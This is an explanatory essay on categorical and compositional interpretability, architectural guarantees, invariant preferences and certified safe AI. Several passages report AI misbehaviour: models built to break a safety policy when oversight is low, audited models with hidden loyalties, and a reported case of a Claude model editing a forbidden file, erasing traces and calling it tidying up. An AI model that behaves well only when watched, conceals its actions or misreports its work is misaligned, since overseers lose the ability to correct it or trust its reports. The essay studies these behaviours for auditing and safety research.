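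Inference equivariance means that a user can predict what the model will do. The user translates the inputs into familiar terms and applies a mental model to them. The answer must match what comes from running the classifier and translating its output. For two detectors the check takes four rows, but every further yes-or-no feature doubles the table. A black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion checks a second, going through them would take 40 trillion years. (Barbiero and colleagues say this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but there are about 10⁸⁰ of those. A 17 × 17 image would be large enough.)

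They address this problem with information invariance, which requires a smaller summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output. For the detectors, a single bit z, equal to 1 if they disagree, is enough, and the table shrinks to two rows. But someone still has to show that nothing apart from z affects the answer. This is easy if the network's wiring forces everything through z, but otherwise it can be as hard as the original check.

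Concept-closure invariance requires the model's terms and the user's terms to apply to the same things. Translating "black" as "noir" passes because both words cover the same objects, while translating it as "un" fails. If a user reads z = 1 as "a detector is broken", the translation is sound only if the user would say this in exactly the cases where the detectors disagree. If the user would also say it when burnt toast sets off both detectors, the translation is unsound, because the detectors agree in that case.

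Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a student who can reason only with weighted sums, σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). The student needs b = β to match the classifier when both detectors are silent, and w₁ = w₂ = α to match it when exactly one goes off. But when both go off, the student's sum is 2α + β and the classifier's is β, so the student gets this case wrong unless α is zero. A researcher who can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) gets every case right by subtracting 2α times that term, so the classifier is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

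The verdict depends on the features chosen as well as the user. If z replaces x₁ and x₂, the student needs only σ(αz + β), which is a weighted sum, and so passes.

Naming a reference user makes interpretability testable in principle. It also answers a standard objection, that no universal definition can exist because people and tasks differ. But Barbiero and colleagues assume that someone has already described the user's possible mental models as a mathematical class. It's hard to see how anyone would do that for a safety auditor, so the description of the user retains much of the vagueness of "human-friendly".

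Composition is a better way to avoid an exponential number of checks. Suppose a classifier takes 100 yes-or-no inputs and reports whether an odd number of them are "yes". As a single block, its truth table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows to check. If it is built from 99 identical boxes in series, each reporting whether its two inputs differ, a user needs to check only one four-row table and the wiring. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, observe that inference equivariance follows if the interpretation is a functor. This is the best argument for category theory at this point in the chain of argument, though it helps only if the model has boxes that someone can interpret.

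Gauderis and colleagues find the strict symmetries difficult to apply to ordinarily trained networks, and propose a graded measure instead. They count the bits needed to state an explanation, plus the bits needed to correct it until it matches the model. An explanation of a part must also be detailed enough to reconstruct that part to within a chosen tolerance. This rules out labelling every part "a mathematical function", which is true but useless. One portion of the total depends only on the model, so a computer could minimise it. The other portion measures how far the parts are from human concepts, and remains subjective. Gauderis and colleagues leave practical tools to future work.

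### Explanations that agree but do not combine

People usually explain large models piecemeal, one circuit or one kind of input at a time. In mathematics, a sheaf is a structure in which local pieces that agree on their overlaps always combine into exactly one whole. In *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems*, Paul Wang (2026) shows that explanations don't generally form a sheaf.

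The counterexample is a machine with four states and two inputs, a and b:

| State | On input a | On input b |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | outputs 0, stays | outputs 0, goes to s₂ |
| s₁ | outputs 1, stays | outputs 1, stays |
| s₂ | outputs 1, goes to s₁ | outputs 1, goes to s₁ |
| s₃ | outputs 1, stays | outputs 1, goes to s₂ |

The explanations treat a and b as the same input. One covers s₀, s₁ and s₂, and describes s₀ as "always outputs 0" and s₁ and s₂ as "always outputs 1". A second covers s₁, s₂ and s₃, and describes all three as "always outputs 1". The two agree on s₁ and s₂, the states they share.

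But they can't be combined. On input b, both s₀ and s₃ lead to s₂. If s₀ always outputs 0 and s₃ always outputs 1, the machine must keep producing 0s after it reaches s₂ from s₀, and 1s after it reaches s₂ from s₃. No single description of s₂ as a destination allows both.

However, the description of s₀ was wrong from the start. On input b, the real machine outputs 0, moves to s₂ and outputs 1 from then on, so "always outputs 0" is right for one step only. Wang's definitions permit this because they use separate maps for the states before and after a step. In the first explanation, s₂ counts as "always 1" when the machine starts there and as "always 0" when it arrives there from s₀. If a single map had to cover both, the first three states would have no explanation. Input a keeps the machine in s₀ and input b takes it to s₂, so if a and b count as the same input, s₀ and s₂ need the same description,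 which is impossible because s₀ outputs 0 and s₂ outputs 1.

Running the machine for two steps would have exposed the bad explanation, so the example doesn't show that good local explanations can fail to combine. Local explanations do combine if each uses a single map and no step leads out of the states it covers, because each must then predict the real outputs forever. They can fail to combine when steps lead elsewhere. Someone who explains s₀ alone can describe it as "always 0" without contradiction, because the 1s appear only after the machine leaves s₀. Explanations of a single layer or circuit have a similar limitation, so auditors need to check what happens after the computation leaves that part of the model.

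Wang also proves a positive theorem for explanations without memory, which map each simplified input directly to a simplified output. Each simplified input lumps many raw inputs together. Given continuity and a closed, bounded space of inputs, local explanations always combine if and only if no lump splits into separate pieces in a way that persists in neighbouring lumps.

For example, suppose an image classifier is confident about dogs in daylight and doubtful about them at night, and the simplified input records only "dog". If there are no photographs between day and night, one rule is correct for the day photographs and another for the night ones, but no rule about dogs alone covers both. If the photographs cover every light level in between, explanations that agree where they overlap must give the same answer from day to night, so they combine. A gap like the one between day and night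 in the first case could separate a model's behaviour in tests from its behaviour in use, if the people explaining it had no term for the difference.

Three approximate explanations can also conflict even when every two of them are compatible. Suppose their answers lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and an error of up to 1.1 is allowed for each. The midpoint of a side is 1 away from two of the corners, so any two explanations can share an answer. But no answer is within 1.1 of all three corners, because even the centre is about 1.155 from each. An auditor who compared the explanations only in pairs would miss the conflict.

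Wang is candid that the categorical framework supplied the questions and not the proofs, which use ordinary topology and geometry.

### Whether a readable model would reveal a bad goal

The last premise looks convincing in simple cases. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that violates a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Anyone who saw this rule drawn as a decision tree would know what was wrong.

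In a larger model, the labels might be wrong. Gauderis and colleagues warn that labels based only on a model's structure may not reflect what its parts do. A box labelled "helpfulness" might track whether the user approves, and an auditor who trusted the label would miss flattery.

Even if every part of an AI system is correctly named, the parts can cause harm in combination. For example, one part might estimate whether anyone is watching, which is useful for deciding when to ask for help, and another might pick the plan with the highest expected reward. Neither is harmful alone, but together they could produce a system that behaves well only when observed. A property of the whole need not follow from the same property of the parts, as with the lax properties of Petri nets. A diagram would help here because an auditor could see the wire between the two parts and cut it. But a no-influence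 argument covers only the wires, and the second part could still get much the same information from a clock if people watch the system only during office hours.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that an auditor who finds a deceptive mechanism may not be able to tell from that evidence alone whether its goal came from training, the prompt or the software around the model. The remedy depends on the source, since a developer can rewrite a prompt in minutes but may have to retrain a model to remove a goal it learned.

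The AI company Anthropic defines misalignment in a way that makes reading a model's internals central. The August 2026 version, quoted by the blogger Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, covers computations inside a model even if nobody can observe them. Under this definition, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable. That understanding may require interpretability tools that do not yet exist.

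### What tools for ordinary models can already do

Building readable models is worthwhile for safety only if researchers can learn more from them than from studying ordinary models after training. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditing a language model for hidden objectives is feasible by training a model with one and running a blind auditing game. They analysed eight techniques, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026).

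Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger test, *AuditBench*. They built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that the models don't disclose when asked. They then gave an automated investigator various tools to find these behaviours. The most effective tools questioned the target model from outside, using other AI models to generate diverse prompts.

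Zhong and colleagues tested how much examining a model's internals helps in predicting its decisions. They trained 720 small language models, each to follow a hidden decision tree over ten named fields. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict further decisions. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. In the other cases, tools based on gradients, which measure how sensitive a decision is to each field, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Neither circuit tracing nor sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's activity into separate concepts, gave a reliable benefit.

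A decision tree is a standard example of an interpretable model, and *Pando* shows how much interpretability is lost when an ordinary network implements the same rule. Zhong and colleagues found that many tools mainly detected which fields and values were present, not which ones drove the decision.

Tools that examine a model's internal activity have done better in some investigations of advanced models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of this activity during training. In one case, the model inserted code that gave it permission to edit a file it was not supposed to touch, then removed the traces and described this as tidying up. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that researchers found internal representations of "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" active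 at the time. A tool that translates internal activity into words produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic described such cover-ups as extremely rare.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which a misconfiguration gave Claude models access to the open internet during cybersecurity tests. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company regretted having earlier drawn strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. The new assessment combined analysis of the models' internal activity with other methods, such as rerunning parts of the transcripts.

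These successes are compatible with the weak results in *Pando*. The researchers who studied Mythos Preview already had a suspicious action to explain, which is easier than recovering an unknown rule from ten examples. They also had no planted rule to check their answer against. Tools that work on today's models may also fail on models that resist them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, finds that lie detectors based on internal activity reach reasonable accuracy but work less well against sophisticated deception and models trained to evade them.

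Compositionally interpretable models have no comparable record. Tull and colleagues illustrate their explanations with toy examples, and neither Barbiero and colleagues nor Gauderis and colleagues test whether an auditor with a readable model catches more bad goals. Category theory is also not the only way to pursue readable models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys work on readable language models under five design principles, including explicit modules and alignment with human concepts, and none of the five requires category theory.

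Related mathematics can also help with models that already exist. In *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, Grant and Wang (Peng, not Paul) use sheaf methods to separate the internal activity of trained transformers into directions that stay stable when someone rephrases a sentence and directions that change. In five models with up to 13 billion parameters, the changeable directions had between 3.5 and 26.5 times as much causal influence on the output as comparable control directions. The method is useful for studying a network, but it does not label the directions in human terms.

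Tull and colleagues see two ways forward. One is to accept the extra work of building a readable model by hand where the stakes are high, as in decisions on bail or loans. The other is to keep an opaque network and show that it behaves approximately like a readable causal model. This would suit large language models better, but Gauderis and colleagues cite a finding by Sutter and others that any high-level explanation can be matched to any network unless one assumes that the network represents concepts linearly. Without that assumption, a match is not evidence that the explanation is true.

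## Guarantees built into a network's architecture

Developers can limit what a network computes even if they cannot read its weights. Some architectures guarantee that a network has a certain property, whatever weights it learns, and anyone can check this from the wiring before training starts. For safety, this could be more useful than a readable diagram, because the property would hold even if nobody examined the trained model. The value of this approach depends on which properties an architecture can guarantee and how much performance the network loses as a result.

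### Symmetry

Suppose a network takes two numbers, and their order should not affect the answer. One way to ensure this is to build it as

f(x, y) = g(x) + g(y),

where g is itself a network of any size. Swapping the inputs gives g(y) + g(x), which is the same number. This is true for every possible g, including one with random weights.

Training alone gives a weaker assurance. Suppose the network computes w₁x + w₂y, and training leaves it with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.98. The inputs 3 and 5 give 7.90 in one order and 7.94 in the other, a difference a tester might attribute to rounding. But the inputs 1,000 and 0 give 1,000 in one order and 980 in the other. Building the guarantee into the architecture also reduces the number of examples needed. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and a network that adds up g of each input needs training on only one of them.

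The restriction can exclude more than its designer intended. If g returns a single number, f cannot compute the product xy, even though order doesn't matter in multiplication. Setting y = x would require g(x) = x²/2, and f(x, y) would then be (x² + y²)/2 rather than xy. The designer can fix this by letting g return the pair (x, x²) and adding a final step. The pairs add up to S = x + y and Q = x² + y², and the final step computes (S² − Q)/2, which equals xy.

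Sometimes the output should change along with the input. If someone shifts a photograph to the left, a map of where the faces are should shift left too. This property is called equivariance, and an architecture can force it by restricting a layer's weights. For example, a layer might turn (x, y) into (ax + by, cx + dy), with the requirement that swapping the inputs swaps the outputs. Swapped inputs produce (bx + ay, dx + cy), which must equal (cx + dy, ax + by) for every x and y. So a = d and b = c, which leaves two free weights instead of four. The same reasoning applied to shifts of an image gives the convolutional layer, a standard component of image recognition. Researchers call the study of architectures derived from symmetries "geometric deep learning".

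### From symmetries to lists and trees

The transformations in geometric deep learning form a group, so each has an inverse that undoes it. Swaps and shifts have inverses, but many steps in ordinary programs do not. For example, when a route planner keeps only the shorter of two paths, the longer one can't be recovered from the result. *Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) proposes "categorical deep learning" to cover such steps as well.

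Their main tool is the monad. Roughly speaking, a monad is a rule for building expressions, and an algebra for that monad is a rule for evaluating them. In the case of a group, an expression has the form "apply the transformation T to x", and evaluating it means carrying out the transformation. A homomorphism is a function f between two algebras that gives the same result whether one evaluates an expression and then applies f, or applies f to the ingredients and then evaluates. For a group, this condition is

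f(T·x) = T·f(x),

which is equivariance. The survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) explains that the generalisation keeps this condition and replaces the group with other monads, or with functors that lack a monad's extra structure.

Lists are a simple case. A list is either empty or an item h in front of a shorter list t. The homomorphism condition becomes

f(empty) = r₀

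f(h, t) = r₁(h, f(t)).

If r₁ is a trainable function, this is a recurrent network, which works through a sequence one item at a time. For a tree with branches l and r, the second equation becomes f(l, r) = r₁(f(l), f(r)), and the network follows the branches of a sentence's grammar or a program's syntax. Jules Hedges, writing for the CyberCat Institute, says a designer could encode the grammar of a programming language in an architecture almost mechanically.

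The equations for lists guarantee that if two lists give the same result, they will still give the same result as each other when the same item is put in front of both. Averaging doesn't have this property. The lists (2, 4) and (3) both have an average of 3, but with a 9 in front their averages are 5 and 6. A network of this kind therefore can't compute averages if it carries only the average so far from step to step, but it can if it carries the sum and the count. A network that could carry the whole list could compute anything, so the guarantee would exclude nothing.

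Gavranović and colleagues also describe how parts of a network share weights. A network with two cells has two sets of parameters, so it is a function on P × P × A. Supplying both sets through the copying map p ↦ (p, p) makes the cells use the same weights. This lets the theory describe a whole recurrent network, including its non-linear steps, whereas geometric deep learning typically handles one linear layer at a time.

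*Position* ends with a much more ambitious hypothesis, that networks could learn only verifiably correct arguments or code, and calls its approach "the right path to AI compliance and safety". It supports this with mathematics, and its main text contains no experiments. Its most concrete suggestion is a network that can learn only well-typed functions, meaning functions that accept and return the right kinds of data. This would prevent some bugs, but a well-typed function could still be unsafe, such as one that takes a list of files and returns the list without the audit logs.

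Another of their examples is fairness, where an architecture can make a model's answer independent of a protected characteristic such as sex. This guarantee covers only the symmetry the designer specified. Even if switching the recorded sex from "male" to "female" can't change the answer, the model may still infer sex from height.

### Networks that obey a logic

In *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, Nye (2025) tries to extend the approach from symmetries to reasoning. Nye says in the abstract that the construction makes logical violations "mathematically impossible".

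Nye starts with a set of logical connectives and the laws they obey, and turns these into a category called a Lawvere theory. Its objects are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a morphism from n to 1 is an operation with n inputs. Formulas that the laws make equal are the same morphism. A functor then sends each connective to a neural layer, and each law becomes an equation that the layers' weights must satisfy. The general theorem is meant to cover any logic with finitely many connectives and axioms, but Nye works out the details only for propositional logic, the logic of AND, OR and NOT:

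x AND y = σ(β(x + y − 1.5))

x OR y = σ(β(x + y − 0.5))

NOT x = σ(β(1 − 2x))

Here 1 means true, 0 means false, σ is the function from the smoke-detector classifier, and β controls how sharp the layers are. At β = 10, "1 AND 1" gives 0.993 and "1 AND 0" gives 0.007. Nye proves that these errors approach 0 as β grows without limit, if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

x AND y equals y AND x exactly at any β because AND gives its two inputs equal weight, for the same reason that order didn't matter in g(x) + g(y). Other laws, such as x AND x = x, can hold only approximately. σ never outputs exactly 0, so no finite weights satisfy this law when x is 0. Nye's training method is supposed to keep the weights on the surface where all the laws hold. With this law included, that surface is empty, so the method can satisfy the laws only to within a tolerance.

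The laws can fail completely on inputs between 0 and 1. Under De Morgan's law, NOT (x AND y) equals (NOT x) OR (NOT y). Let x = y = 0.6 and β = 20. Then x AND y is about 0.002, so the left side is almost exactly 1. NOT 0.6 is about 0.018, so the right side is about 0.0001. Nye recommends a high β for safety-critical uses, but raising β pushes the left side closer to 1 and the right side closer to 0. An image recogniser that assigned 60 per cent confidence to each of two objects would supply these inputs. Nye leaves the connection to vision and language models for future work.

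Nye's main theorem is that every "structurally logical" network arises from this construction. The definition of such a network already requires its layers to implement the connectives and its weights to satisfy the laws, so the theorem mostly translates the definition into categorical language. It's also unclear what such a network would learn, since the developer chooses the formula, the wiring matches it, and the laws largely fix the layers. Nye reports no experiments that might show this.

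Even an architecture that perfectly prevented a network from violating propositional logic would do little about bad goals. In *Pando*, the rule for breaking a safety policy is an AND of three conditions, and such a network could follow that rule without error.

### Invariant preferences

Hedges's proposal, which the CyberCat Institute published soon after *Position*, directly targets a system's goals. An architecture with "invariant preferences" would make a system act to bring about some states of the world and avoid others, no matter what it learned. Hedges doesn't require the system to have intentions, and gives a thermostat as an extreme example of a machine with preferences set by its designer. The guarantee would be the first line of defence, alongside supervision and other checks on the deployed system.

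The proposal implies four steps:

1. People decide which states of the world are good and bad.
2. Researchers work out how preference, which actions optimise, relates to loss, which training minimises.
3. They express the preferences as a structure that an architecture can carry, as a convolutional layer carries a symmetry.
4. Developers train the network, and the preferences survive whatever the training does to the weights.

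Hedges leaves the first step to the many people already working on it and would begin with the second. The softmax function is one existing link between preference and loss. It gives each action a probability proportional to e^(u/τ), where u is the action's value and τ is a "temperature". If two actions have values of 2 and 0, the better one has a probability of 88 per cent at τ = 1 and 98 per cent at τ = 0.5. Training can then minimise the loss −ln p, where p is the probability of the preferred action. But the worse action keeps some probability at every temperature above zero, so softmax can make the better action likely but can't guarantee it. The loss also covers only the situations in the training data, whereas an invariant preference has to apply in every situation.

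For the third step, Hedges suspects that preferences are coalgebraic. An algebra assembles parts into a result, as a recurrent network does with the items in a list. A coalgebra does the reverse, unfolding a state into behaviour. A controller is an example, since its current state determines, for each input, an output and a next state. Hedges's reason is that preferences concern a network's outputs, while geometric symmetries concern its inputs. Hedges offers this as a hint in the post, without developing it or addressing the difficulty that a network's outputs are actions, while its preferences are supposed to be about the world.

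### Excluding an action and excluding its consequence

Suppose, for example, that a controller manages a water tank during heavy rain and can open the inlet, close the drain or leave both alone. Either of the first two actions will make the tank overflow. The network gives the actions scores of 5, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent, so the tank overflows about 98 per cent of the time.

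The designer can easily change the output layer so that it can't select a, whatever the weights are. The probabilities are then 73 per cent for b and 27 per cent for c, so the tank still overflows 73 per cent of the time. Training that rewards a high water level can push the probability of b towards 100 per cent without breaking the guarantee.

To exclude the overflow itself, the output layer would have to block every action that leads to one, and it would need a world model to identify those actions. The architecture could then guarantee that the controller never takes an action predicted to lead to an overflow, but the real tank could still overflow if the prediction was wrong. There might also be no safe action left, because all three actions lead to an overflow once the tank is full and the rain is still falling. The designer therefore has to find a set of states in which some permitted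 action always keeps the system inside the set, and the architecture doesn't supply that set.

Hedges acknowledges that this approach depends on an accurate world model, and adds that the system might systematically deceive itself for long-term gain, as many people do. In the tank, this could happen if the same reward trained both the controller and its world model. Suppose the output layer blocks any action with a predicted overflow risk above 1 per cent, and the true risk of closing the drain is 10 per cent. Training could raise the reward by lowering the prediction to 0.9 per cent. The output layer would then allow the action while working exactly as designed, because it relies on a false prediction.

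One defence is to train the world model only on how well it predicts. Hedges points to reinforcement learning methods that separate learning about the world from pursuing reward. The separation is incomplete if the controller also decides what data the world model receives. For example, if the controller never closes the drain in the rain, it will never collect the data that would correct the model's mistakes about what happens when the drain is closed in the rain.

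Invariant preferences remain a proposal. ARIA's list of theory projects funded under Safeguarded AI does not include it, though Hedges's colleagues at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification are listed for a programming language. Besides the proposal, the CyberCat Institute has filed two posts under AI safety, Master's post on local safety and one about value chains. The institute's later posts cover dynamic pricing, typechecking and a generalisation of transformers, and none is a sequel to the proposal.

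### What Symbolica promised and what it built

Symbolica, a start-up whose staff included Gavranović and Lessard, made the best-funded attempt to turn categorical deep learning into a product. Its founder, the former Tesla engineer George Morgan, promised "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer" (Goldman, *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit*, 2024). Morgan also said that developers would know what was inside the models and how they made decisions. The company had by then raised $33 million, according to VentureBeat.

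In a comment on Baez's *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024), Gavranović and Lessard explained that Symbolica had first tried to make learning more efficient by rewriting hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. When that approach proved unviable, the company turned to categorical deep learning, about five months before the funding announcement. Baez wrote in February 2025 that Morgan had never been fully convinced by category theory, and that after continued disagreements Morgan fired some of the category theorists and another resigned. Non-disclosure agreements prevent those who left from giving their own account in public.

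Symbolica's best-known results since then come from Agentica, a framework for running other companies' language models. It gives a model a Python session that stays open, so that the model can run code, keep objects in memory and hand subtasks to further copies of itself. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes an agent written in 350 lines of Python. Symbolica tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few example grids:

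| Model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per task, alone | Cost per task, with Agentica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 50% | $1.37 | $10.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 70% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 85% | $3.81 | $6.94 |

Symbolica's headline comparison gives GPT-5.2 alone a score of 60 per cent, but that score and the $2.05 cost cover only 107 of the 120 puzzles. Agentica helped all three models. But changing the model from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which also had a larger reasoning budget, added 51 percentage points, while adding Agentica to Opus 4.6 added only 6.

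The result that attracted the most attention was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 36.08 per cent on the 25 public games, with 7 completed, for $1,005. The model was again Claude Opus 4.6, which by itself scored 0.25 per cent for $8,900. The gain therefore came from software around an existing language model. This is impressive engineering, but it is not evidence of how well a categorical architecture would perform.

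Symbolica still describes its main research as a program-writing system built on a "non-LLM categorical architecture". It says it hasn't solved the problem and that success is not guaranteed, and it presents Agentica as a first step. All five posts on Symbolica's blog between December 2025 and March 2026 are about Agentica. Agentica checks the types of the data in its Python session, which the company calls standard practice, but these checks don't constrain what the language model learned in training.

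### The cost in performance

Built-in structure doesn't have to make a network worse. Convolutional layers succeeded because images have the symmetry that the layers assume. Self-attention, the transformer's central operation, also has a symmetry, in that reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way. Gavranović and colleagues count it among the layers that geometric deep learning can derive. But word order matters in language, so this guarantee would make the model worse. Developers deliberately break it by adding information about each word's position, while keeping the efficient structure.

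Restrictions that make a system fully readable have reduced performance more. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a puzzle solver with no neural network, whose reasoning people can read in full. It scores 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where Opus 4.6 with Agentica scores 85.28 per cent. AlexNot costs $0.000035 per task, about 200,000 times less than the Opus system, so it could suit narrow jobs where cost and transparency matter more than ability. The paper doesn't use category theory, so its result is only indirect evidence of how much performance a categorical model would lose.

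Part of the case for categorical architectures in 2024 was that ordinary ones would hit a limit. Gavranović argued in the comments on Baez's post that transformers can learn symmetries but fail at structured recursion, where a program solves a problem by solving smaller versions of it. Ordinary language models can now work around much of this problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a semi-private set of games with a minimal interface, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its earlier reasoning. (Symbolica used the public games, so its score isn't directly comparable.) Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules. When it could run code, it also wrote its own search algorithms and planners.

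A model that can write and run a recursive program needs less recursion in its own layers. Hand-built structure can even hurt performance. The team behind one prize-winning ARC-AGI-3 entry told ARC Prize that its gains came from better base models and the ability to handle images, and that hand-crafted tools had made the results worse.

Research on categorical architectures continues. Mahadevan's tutorial on them, *Unifying Attention and Diffusion with Kan Extension Transformers* (2026), was given at a major machine learning conference in July and opened with trustworthy AI. But the performance argument for these architectures is weaker than it was in 2024, so the case for them increasingly depends on the value of their guarantees. Developers can already get some specific guarantees, such as that a controller will never select a particular action, by changing the output layer of an ordinary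 network.

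## World models, specifications and proof certificates

A guarantee about the consequences of an AI's actions, and not just the actions themselves, requires a description of the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of highly capable AI systems should have to provide such a guarantee in quantitative form, as other safety-critical industries do. David Dalrymple ran ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme at the time, and the co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

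### The case for guarantees

Their case starts with the limits of testing. Experts examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only as long as other drivers behave as they did during the test. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

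Dalrymple and colleagues call for a world model and a specification, as ARIA's programme does. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The specification sets the acceptable level of risk, ideally after public deliberation. A verifier then provides a guarantee, which may be a proof certificate or a weaker numerical assurance.

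Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Dalrymple and colleagues can often avoid this problem by checking what the AI produces, such as a plan or a program, instead of the AI itself. They add that a readable world model may be easier to get than a readable AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than any strategy for playing it well. But if the AI produces another large neural network, such as a controller, the verifier still has to deal with that network's weights.

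Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 (no numerical guarantee) to 10 (a proof that people can read and check), and they want at least an 8. They grade world models on a separate scale, with black-box simulators near the bottom and models derived from the laws of physics near the top. A high grade on one scale can't make up for a low grade on the other. For example, a perfect proof about a black-box simulator shows only that the simulator never predicts harm.

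### A certificate for a water tank

One kind of certificate for a random system is a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. If this quantity is never negative, starts at 0.01, and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 per cent.

Take a tank with water levels 0 to 3, where 3 means that it overflows. At each step the level rises by one with probability 1/11 and falls by one with probability 10/11. The run ends if the tank empties or overflows, and it starts at level 1. A suitable V is:

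| Level | V now | Average V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (empty) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 (start) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 (overflow) | 1 | 1 |

At level 1, for example, the average after one step is (1/11) × 0.1 + (10/11) × 0.001 = 0.01.

To see why this bounds the risk, let P be the chance that the tank has overflowed by step T. V starts at 0.01 and never rises on average, so its average at step T is at most 0.01. The runs that overflowed contribute P × 1 to that average, and the other runs contribute at least 0, so P is at most 0.01. Since this holds for every T, it also holds for the chance of ever overflowing. The exact chance is 9/999, or about 0.9 per cent, so the certificate's bound of 1 per cent is only slightly too high.

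Finding V may take ingenuity, but checking it takes only one comparison per level. The check also catches mistakes. Suppose the run continues when the tank is empty, and rain then refills it to level 1 with probability 1/11. The average V after a step from level 0 is now about 0.0018, which is more than the 0.001 at level 0, so the certificate fails. This is the correct result, because the tank is certain to overflow eventually.

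Real controllers have too many states to list in a table, and often a continuous range of them. Engineers can instead train a neural network to represent V, and the checker then has to check whole regions of states at once. Ammann wants AI to search for certificates this way, while the program that checks them stays small enough to trust.

### One language for many kinds of model

Unlike the tank, which needs only one kind of mathematics, an electricity grid needs several. Engineers might describe its voltages with differential equations, its equipment failures with a Markov process, its repair crews with a Petri net and its controller with a neural network. A guarantee about the grid has to remain valid when translated between any of these descriptions. If each pair of formalisms needs its own translation, four formalisms need 6 translations and ten need 45. If each formalism is instead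 translated into a common language, ten formalisms need only 10 translations.

ARIA asked for such a language in its 2024 call for theory proposals. It listed more than twenty kinds of model, including open games, and wanted the language to combine known probabilities with outcomes that nobody can assign a probability to. Models of different kinds should work side by side, feed into one another, or replace one another as a system changes mode. The language should also handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box.

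Category theory is a natural candidate because it describes how parts combine without fixing what the parts are. Ammann points out that Petri nets, circuits and program syntax trees are all diagrams in the categorical sense, and hopes for something like the 1970 relational model, the basis for the database language SQL. This shared structure is a reason to expect a common way of connecting models, but it doesn't show that one proof method will work well for all of them, since finding a certificate for a differential equation may require a quite different search from finding one for a program.

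### Grass, rabbits and foxes

*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025), written with ARIA funding, sets out the most developed proposal for the common language. An operad is a mathematical structure for operations with several inputs, and here the operations are ways of connecting several systems to form one. "Double" refers to a second kind of arrow, which compares systems instead of connecting them.

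The Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) gives a small example from CatColab, the institute's browser-based modelling tool. The example starts with a pattern of two variables and two links. Prey feeds Predator, so more prey leads to more predators, and Predator eats Prey, so more predators lead to less prey. In Libkind and Myers's terms, this pattern is a system, and the two variables it exposes are its interface.

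The modeller then makes two copies of the pattern. In one copy, Prey becomes Grass and Predator becomes Rabbit, and in the other, Prey becomes Rabbit and Predator becomes Fox. This wiring is the interaction, and it is separate from the systems, so the modeller could apply it to two different patterns with the same interfaces. Applying it to the two copies gives a model with three variables and four links, in which rabbits are both predator and prey.

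Equations combine in the same way. Choose units in which every rate is 1, and let each copy of the pattern have the rules

prey′ = prey − prey × predator

predator′ = prey × predator − predator.

Both copies contribute to the rabbits, and gluing adds the contributions. With G, R and F for grass, rabbits and foxes, the result is

G′ = G − GR

R′ = (GR − R) + (R − RF)

F′ = RF − F.

Maps, the arrows that compare systems, include simulations, simplifications and behaviours. A steady state is a map from a system that never changes. G = R = 1 is a steady state of one copy, and R = F = 1 is a steady state of the other. Both have the rabbit population R at 1, so they combine into a steady state of the whole system, with all three populations at 1.

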